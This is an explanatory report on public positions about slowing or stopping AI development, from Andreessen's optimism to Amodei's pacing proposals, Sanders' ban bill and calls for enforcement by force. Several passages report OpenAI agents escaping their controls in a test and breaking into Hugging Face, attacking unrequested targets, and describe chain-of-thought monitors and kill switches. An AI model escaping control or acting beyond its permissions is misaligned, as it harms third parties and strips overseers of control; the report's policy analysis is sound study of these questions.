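# Public positions on stopping AI, from technological optimism to force against data centres

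## What could be stopped, and by whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or research. Since the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a handful of firms have built steadily more capable systems, and public figures disagree about whether they should continue. Some want development at full speed. Others want to slow it, pause it or ban it above some level, and a few hold that governments should back such a ban with military force. They disagree partly over values and partly over three questions of fact: whether the record of earlier technologies predicts how AI will turn out, whether people can switch off a system that goes wrong, and whether one country can check that another has stopped.

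The word "stop" covers very different acts, and news reports often blur them. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that his company had delayed the first stage of building its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models". But the essay that carried the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Knowing how a model is built helps to tell these acts apart.

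### From chips to a released model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one requires specialised hardware. Nvidia and a few competitors design chips that do vast numbers of simple calculations at once, and an operator installs tens of thousands of them in a data centre, which can draw as much electricity as a town. Governments already have some control over this hardware. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei backs three US bills that would extend it. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, another would restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

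The chips then carry out a training run, the computation that produces a model before anyone uses it. The model starts as a very long list of random numbers, called parameters or weights. During pretraining, the long first stage, a program gives the model some text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good score. No one writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so developers discover it largely by testing the model. This is why they worry about misalignment, in which a system pursues ends its makers or users did not intend.

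If the tests satisfy the company, it releases the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and charge customers to query them. Other developers publish the weights, and then anyone with the hardware can run a copy. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) describes Amazon's Ergo, an open-weights model released on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and fills 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. That is too large for a laptop, but a great many firms have a rack of AI chips that could run it.

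Inference means running a finished model. Both training and inference use computing power, or compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes two for each token the model handles. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so inference takes 2 × 55 billion, or 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP a token. Suppose Amazon trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The training run would have taken 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the finished model needs to write 60 trillion tokens. This imbalance helps explain why people who want a halt tend to target training, which is one huge job at a few sites, rather than inference, which comes in small pieces that can run almost anywhere.

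Developers also use the AI systems at the end of the chain to build new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, in the extreme case with no human involvement. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet manage the extreme case but may be able to in the near future.

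### Four things to stop

An engineer can stop a running system. In July 2026, agents (models that use software tools to act over many steps) escaped their controls during a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI then rebuilt its emergency procedure, which Axios describes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, the working that a model writes out on the way to an answer, and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. No single switch turns off a strong system, because it runs across many machines. The model's weights stay in storage during a pause, so the company can start it again the next morning.

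Switching off can also mean withdrawing a released model from use, and the US government has shown that it can bring this about. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the models, but the company had to disable both for every customer to comply. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Anthropic's other models remained available, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

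The order worked because Anthropic had never published Fable 5's weights. It would not work for Ergo, because Amazon could remove the model from Bedrock, its cloud service, but could not recall the copies customers had downloaded.

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, want the government to have a standing power to shut down AI models. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", according to Lieu's office. Neither sponsor opposes the technology, and it is possible to support an off switch without wanting to slow AI development. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

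A company can stop a training run, which delays or prevents the next model. In August 2026 OpenAI had its largest reinforcement learning run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic's six-week delay was milder, since the company postponed a start date and did not interrupt work already under way. These pauses don't affect existing models, including some that have not been released to the public. GPT-5.6 Sol was still in testing when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in, as DW pointed out, so a promise to keep dangerous products off the market would not have prevented the break-in.

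Ending a whole line of development is a much larger task, because it means that nobody anywhere builds the next model, or any model past a certain point. No engineer, company or single government can bring that about alone. While OpenAI and Anthropic held back in the autumn of 2026, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. It would take an alliance of states to stop everyone. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to reach an agreement on AI while Britain holds the presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles: humans keep control and can intervene,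 developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check them, and the public benefits.

None of the four would end a line of development, but the plan still faces difficulty. It has to overcome American reservations and Chinese ambitions, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. In September a White House official had already said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, Stan reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026).

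### The range of positions

Public positions range from no restraint on AI to restraint by armed force. Those at the no-restraint end would accelerate AI development, as the American investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. President Donald Trump's position is close to theirs. He wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a statement reprinted by The New Indian Express, and he has said publicly of rogue machines that "we always have something to stop them".

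Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei is its best-known advocate. He wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days, except for safety research.

A pause halts the largest training runs until a set date or until some condition is met. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would stop work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

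The same bill contains a ban, meaning a legal prohibition on building AI above a stated level, either permanently or until strict conditions are met. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work. Their bill defines it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the problem that a regulator would have to decide when improvement across many skills had become too much. Altman and Brockman also ask for limits on superintelligence, but theirs would rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Casar, who has little patience with company proposals, wrote "Blog posts are nice.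 Laws are better" after Amodei's essay, in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The most forceful option is a ban that states enforce through military or covert action against any project that breaks it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argued for such a ban in TIME magazine in 2023, with enforcement that could include an airstrike on a data centre.

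Private violence, meaning an unlawful attack by individuals or groups on people or property, is a crime, not a further step along this range of policy proposals. Someone who asks governments to enforce a treaty, even by airstrike, is asking for a public decision that legislators can debate and voters can reverse, however alarming one finds the request. An arsonist at a data centre acts without any such decision.

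### Where a single line misleads

People differ separately on how great the danger is, how near it is, and whom they trust with power, although the ordering suggests that they differ only in how frightened they are. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by 2030. Amodei also expects trouble soon, but he denies that the risks have a fixed size and thinks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, believes that capabilities could outrun human control on the present course, but calls itself highly uncertain. Uncertainty does not settle whether to regulate AI quickly. Alexander Voica of the British company Synthesia argued, in a BBC article carried by MyJoyOnline, that a rush to regulate could backfire because no one can predict how AI will evolve.

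People's views on stopping AI are a poor guide to whom they trust. Sasha Luccioni, founder of Sustainable AI, told the BBC that she worries about the companies' greed, not existential risk. Sanders worries about both. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, is just as suspicious of concentrated power, but he attacks Amodei's proposed law because he distrusts the official who would hold a kill switch. On a single scale from optimism to force, Luccioni has no obvious place, and Le Pogam sits next to Trump, even though Trump's remedy is a strong president.

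Some positions also depend on what others do. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the first reason as an objection to an American pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome a pause that included all the relevant parties. The other two reasons would still apply under such an agreement, so his answer is not obvious. Altman's position is even harder to place. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in the post that called for limits, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

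Labels can also hide disagreement. Two people who both favour "slowing down" may have quite different laws in mind. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, the technology critic Ed Zitron complained that nobody had given "a substantive explanation" of the word. Amodei has since given a number of days for part of the slowdown.

### Chronology

- 1951: The British mathematician Alan Turing tells an audience in Manchester to expect machines to take control at some stage.
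- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes an open letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
- 29 March 2023: Yudkowsky answers in TIME that a pause is not enough and calls for a worldwide halt.
- 30 May 2023: Scientists and the heads of leading AI companies sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
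- 6 June 2023: Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World*.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US government directive.
- 23 July 2026: Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, say that they agree.
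- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar present their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei asks Congress for a speed limit, Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence, and Burnham calls for a G20 accord.
- 2 December 2026: Sanders declares AI a national emergency on the Senate floor and, Common Dreams reports, plans to bring his bill back in January.

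## The case of the technological optimists

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) appeared on 6 June, a week after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape. He now runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. Alarm in Washington prompted the essay. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he told the Stratechery podcast that a "hysterical freakout" had reached the capital.

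### The argument of the essay

Andreessen starts from the claim, which he bases on decades of social science, that smarter people do better at almost everything, from work and health to resolving conflicts. He also credits intelligence with science, medicine and transport, and with a standard of living that he puts at 10,000 times that of 4,000 years ago. If AI adds to the intelligence people can use, he expects these gains to continue and speed up. Every child would have a patient tutor, every scientist would have a collaborator, and political leaders would get advice that improves decisions affecting millions. He even expects fewer deaths in war, because AI would help commanders, who now make terrible decisions under pressure and with poor information. He therefore calls the spread of AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children".

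The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, objects that its list of what intelligence has achieved leaves out weapons. A government that wants to kill more people could use better advice to do so. A weaker version of Andreessen's premise is still defensible, that intelligence has made life better on balance. That doesn't show that the benefits would still outweigh the harms if one of the harms were irreversible.

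Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic, like earlier panics over electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He grants that many technologies have caused harm and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern. But he argues that panic inflates the concern until people can no longer deal with the serious part of it.

He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI, unlike animals and people, has not been prepared by billions of years of evolution to compete for survival. It is mathematics and code running on computers, which people build, own and control. He says it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", because it is not alive and will no more come to life than a toaster will. The same premise supports his claim, in a debate with the writer Sam Harris, that people can switch off a system that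 goes wrong.

This argument works well against the film scenario in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers, but less well against misalignment, which requires neither life nor feelings. A system trained to earn good scores can pursue a goal in the sense that it tries another route when the first one fails. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without being alive. An optimist can accept all this and still regard the break-in as an engineering fault that OpenAI can find and repair.

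Andreessen also asks those who predict catastrophe for a testable hypothesis. He wants to know what would prove them wrong and how anyone could tell that the danger was getting close. He says they mostly reply that nobody can prove it won't happen. His request is reasonable, and his opponents could make the same one of him, since he names no AI behaviour in the essay that he would accept as evidence that a system has a goal.

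On jobs, Andreessen relies on a standard economic account. Machines let firms produce more with less, so prices fall. Customers spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire the displaced workers. Wages rise too, because employers compete for workers who produce more. On this account, anyone who expects permanent unemployment assumes a fixed amount of work, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. Andreessen extends the account to an AI that could do all existing human work. Prices would fall almost to zero, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could". This extension is doubtful because displaced workers in earlier waves of automation could do something that the machines could not, and the essay doesn't explain why a firm would still hire a person if AI could do the new jobs as well.

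On inequality, he similarly expects AI to spread beyond the rich, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone, as Tesla did when it moved from an expensive sports car to cheaper models. He is more worried about attempts to make AI output conform to approved values. He argues that social media companies began by removing a little illegal material, and governments and activists then demanded that they remove more and more.

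### Who wants rules, and what would replace them

Andreessen explains the demand for regulation with a distinction from economics between "Baptists" and "bootleggers". When the United States prohibited alcohol in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers made fortunes from it because it removed their legal competitors. In the AI debate, the "Baptists" sincerely believe that the technology threatens humanity, and the "bootleggers" are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says it left the same banks much larger. This outcome, in which regulated firms end up shaping the rules to suit themselves, is usually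 called regulatory capture.

Andreessen admits that identifying who benefits does not settle who is right, but he returns to motives and describes concern about AI risk as an apocalypse cult with paid professionals. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence of people paid to attack AI. It led to Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits along with some causes for concern.

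One danger Andreessen fully accepts is that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He opposes a ban because AI is not a scarce material like plutonium. Anyone can learn to build it from free courses, and open-source versions are multiplying, so he argues that a government could stop it only by monitoring every computer. He would rely first on existing law, which forbids hacking the Pentagon or making a bioweapon, and he knows of no proposed misuse that isn't already a crime. He would also use AI to strengthen computer security and biological defence. He suggests countering faked videos with cryptographic signatures, which people could use to prove that their own material is genuine.

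The comparison with plutonium fits some AI better than other AI. Nobody can recall published weights, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so what people learn from a free online course is not enough. Existing law also has a gap. Criminal law generally requires intent or at least recklessness, and prosecutors may be unable to show either when a model does something that neither its developer nor its user intended. Lieu and Moran wrote their kill switch bill for that situation.

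The last risk Andreessen discusses is the one he considers greatest, that China will achieve global dominance in AI. He says that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that model through its telecoms networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. His answer is the one Ronald Reagan gave for the Cold War: "We win, they lose." He therefore wants large companies and start-ups to build as fast as they can, open source to face no regulatory barriers, and government to work with industry to secure Western dominance. He does not explain how unrestricted open source serves that aim when the Chinese state could use the models too.

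A reader can accept the argument about China while rejecting most of the rest of the essay, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous may still want a democracy to build it first. Amodei, who is far more worried than Andreessen, argues along these lines. But the argument still partly depends on the earlier claim that AI stays under its owners' control, because building AI first is worth little if the builder can't control it.

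### The price of delay

Andreessen published his second text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on 16 October 2023. It reads like a creed, in short lines that often begin "We believe". In its most disputed passage, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death he had in mind.

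Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would host him as a star guest at his next forum on AI. The press was less receptive to his manifesto. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he overreached towards the end, and 404 Media accused him of attacking a straw man, since most critics of the industry like technology. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, read the manifesto as a political programme.

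None of these complaints rebuts the argument about lives, which is simple arithmetic. If AI will eventually prevent D deaths a year, delaying the whole schedule by T years will, in the long run, result in D × T more deaths. This holds even if the benefits build up gradually, because the same build-up happens T years later. For example, if AI drivers would eventually prevent 500,000 road deaths a year, a six-month delay would result in 500,000 × 0.5, or 250,000, more deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people a missing invention would have saved.

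The calculation so far leaves out the reduced risk of catastrophe that supporters of a pause hope to achieve. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a pause that lowers its probability by q saves 8 billion × q lives on average. The pause breaks even when q equals D × T divided by 8 billion. The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Illustrative case | Deaths prevented each year by the delayed AI | Lives lost in a six-month delay | Cut in extinction risk that would offset them |
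|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents 500,000 road deaths a year | 500,000 | 250,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| The same, but existing models can deliver four-fifths of the gain | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| AI prevents half of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year | 30 million | 15 million | about 1 in 530 |

The second case matters because a pause in frontier training leaves existing models in use, so it delays only the benefits that need a better model. The third case is closer to Andreessen's own hopes, which in the 2023 essay include "curing all diseases". Even in that case, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 500 would prevent more deaths than it caused.

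So the optimist must also hold either that the risk is practically zero or that a pause would not reduce it, perhaps because China would carry on regardless or because the delayed AI would have protected people. Andreessen believes versions of both. His demand for a testable hypothesis is also strongest here, because with 8 billion lives at stake, a made-up probability can outweigh many well-documented deaths. A method that puts every speculative danger ahead of documented deaths is a poor guide to policy. Calling the deaths "murder" adds nothing to the calculation, and it presupposes that failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one, a view most legal systems don't follow.

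### Different kinds of optimist

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), writing as investors in new companies, argue in *The Little Tech Agenda* that "Bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech", their term for start-ups. They object to rules that a large company could afford and a small one couldn't, but they don't object to the state as a partner against China.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, goes further. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life and markets are examples, and that AI continues the process. He concludes that people should speed it up, and that central attempts to steer it will fail or do damage. Andreessen named Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of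 his manifesto. He also took the phrase "techno-capital machine", for the combination of markets and innovation, from the British philosopher Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen believes that this machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward".

However, his 2023 essay is hard to reconcile with e/acc. The essay describes AI as a tool that people own and control, much like a toaster, while some followers of e/acc would welcome machines that take over from humanity.

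James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, belongs to a milder group who write about progress in general. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he welcomed the manifesto as support for his own book, *The Conservative Futurist*. He argues that a society's beliefs about technology, and about its own ability to use technology wisely, affect how well people live. That view doesn't depend on any claim about what AI can want, and it allows for caution.

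The writer Venkatesh Rao supports slowing AI development at the frontier because he wants faster progress. His motto in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." He argues that an accident serious enough to bring on a ban would delay progress more than a few months of caution would.

### What the optimists said in 2026

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, became the most prominent opponent of a slowdown that September. He spoke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first call. According to the Vietnamese report *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*, published by Soha, he said that engineers can trace real faults to their causes and repair them, and can guard against others with sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and independent testing modelled on financial audits. He argued that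 probabilities of the end of civilisation have no scientific basis. He also cited alarming predictions that had not come true on schedule, including that AI would replace radiologists and that it would take over 90% of software coding. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, which weakens the second example.

Recursive self-improvement did not worry him either. He described it as combining familiar methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material that AI generates). He also said that laboratories keep this work separate from the products they release, which must pass strict checks. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that answer because one of the models involved had not yet been released.

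At the summit Huang also said that a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Dina treats the remark as weeks old, but it came only days before Huang told CBS News something that sounded like the opposite: "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product, and in the same interview he wanted the industry to go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Amodei could agree with that last statement, but he and Huang disagree about how fast the industry should go.

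Huang put the chance that the world ends by 2030 at 0%, which addresses predictions like Coxon's but doesn't cover the following decade. He also accused the AI companies of having "ulterior reasons" for their warnings, saying they want to escape the laws that already apply to them, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring him back on 23 November, according to Orton (2026) in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

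David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, said in reply to the September calls that if Anthropic and OpenAI have built something dangerous, they should slow down, and that they need no new law to do it. "You guys are the frontier," he told them, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. He objects to a bargain in which the companies slow down in exchange for the regulations they prefer, which he said could amount to "blackmail of the public and the political system". In August, according to Shortform's summary of the All-In podcast, he had already argued that a proposed scheme of self-regulation would work like a government agency with the power to approve models before release. He wanted companies to coordinate on safety openly, through papers, conferences and standards.

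The investor Michael Burry made the bootlegger charge more bluntly, calling the appeals self-serving because "competition is coming up fast" and a slowdown protects the companies in front. Amodei's proposals would bind his own company too, but a rule that restrains a leading company can still preserve its lead. Sacks's alternative, an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, would not have bound Google, which kept releasing models that autumn.

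Andreessen's statements in 2026 were mostly about work. In April he called stories of job losses from AI "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that future programmers would each direct thousands of bots, and he praised AI as a worker that never gets sick and "never files HR complaints". Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, a hostile account, reports these remarks alongside that week's news that Meta was cutting 8,000 jobs and Intuit about 17% of its staff. Layoffs at two companies don't disprove a theory about the whole economy, but they make "all fake" hard to defend. Andreessen also said that programmers who use AI now work longer hours than ever, which fits his theory that more productive workers are in greater demand.

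Horowitz talked mainly about competition and American power. In May he discussed why technological leadership matters for the country's influence abroad (Horowitz and Ulevitch, 2026, *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era*). On 26 July, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, a16z posted an interview in which he defended open models as critical for security, innovation and competition (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). He appeared with Sacks on the All-In podcast on 17 October. Wallstreetcn's Chinese account of that discussion is about finance and a chip shortage that Horowitz expected to last beyond 2028.

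News searches found no response from Andreessen or Horowitz to the summer's incidents or the September calls for a slowdown, although they may have given one. Their firm has continued to promote its earlier case. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a 2023 conversation about the manifesto, and on 16 July it reissued a 2025 discussion with Sacks about the need to enable builders, not slow them down.

### Whether their money matters

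Andreessen, Horowitz and Huang all make money from the growth of AI. Andreessen Horowitz backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to Time. *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026) describes it as the largest American venture capital firm by assets. Huang's company, Nvidia, became the world's most valuable by selling AI chips. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Andreessen is open about his stake, and ends his 2023 essay by saying he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can.

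A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check their claims, especially when listeners would otherwise have to take them on trust. Huang gives no calculation for his 0%, so its weight depends largely on his judgement and impartiality. By contrast, anyone can inspect the premises of the cost-of-delay argument and change its numbers, and the result doesn't depend on who does the calculation. People may also invest in AI because they already believe in it. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, it would also refute those of Amodei and Altman, who both run AI companies that stand to gain from rules that hold back their competitors.

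## Slowing development without stopping it

Many employees of the AI companies also want the option to slow down. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, staff from nearly a dozen firms published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

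The signatories want the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thinks this restraint helped the letter attract so many names, because people could sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and Anthropic also backed the letter. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

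The signatories explain that their employers keep up the pace because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The remedy depends on what a company would do if its rivals slowed down. If it would gladly slow down too, the situation is what game theorists call an assurance game, and the company only needs reliable information about its rivals, which outside inspectors could supply. If it would race ahead anyway because the lead is worth so much, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors could then do little more than document the cheating, and someone would have to impose a penalty.

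### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who is 27, left Anthropic in early September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left without equity because he had been at Anthropic for four months and staff shares don't start to vest until six. This makes it hard to argue that he was talking up the company's value.

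Coxon reported no specific lapse and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in the interview published by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. His testimony is therefore mainly about incentives and what people inside the companies believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him on the second point, replying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

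Coxon wants the companies to coordinate, and he suggested that a temporary pause in improving capabilities might even be necessary. A few days later, his former chief executive was not prepared to go that far.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says two developments persuaded him that AI companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

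He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show the behaviour that worries researchers, and he believes "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would do with the time: improve alignment and day-to-day operations, test models for longer, and advance interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

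If researchers learn most from the most capable models, the best time to slow down is just before the models become dangerous. Nobody knows when that will be, so waiting for better models to study could mean slowing down too late.

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

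Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hassabis is not known to have made a commitment alongside it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and that Musk outlined no policy.

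Even that commitment has been hard to carry out. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, assess its systems and safety practices. But thezvi reports that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### A law with a speed limit

In the sequel of 30 November, Amodei proposes five elements for a federal law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* give the details:

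- Companies would assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and dangers to national security. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous.
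- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.
- Above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

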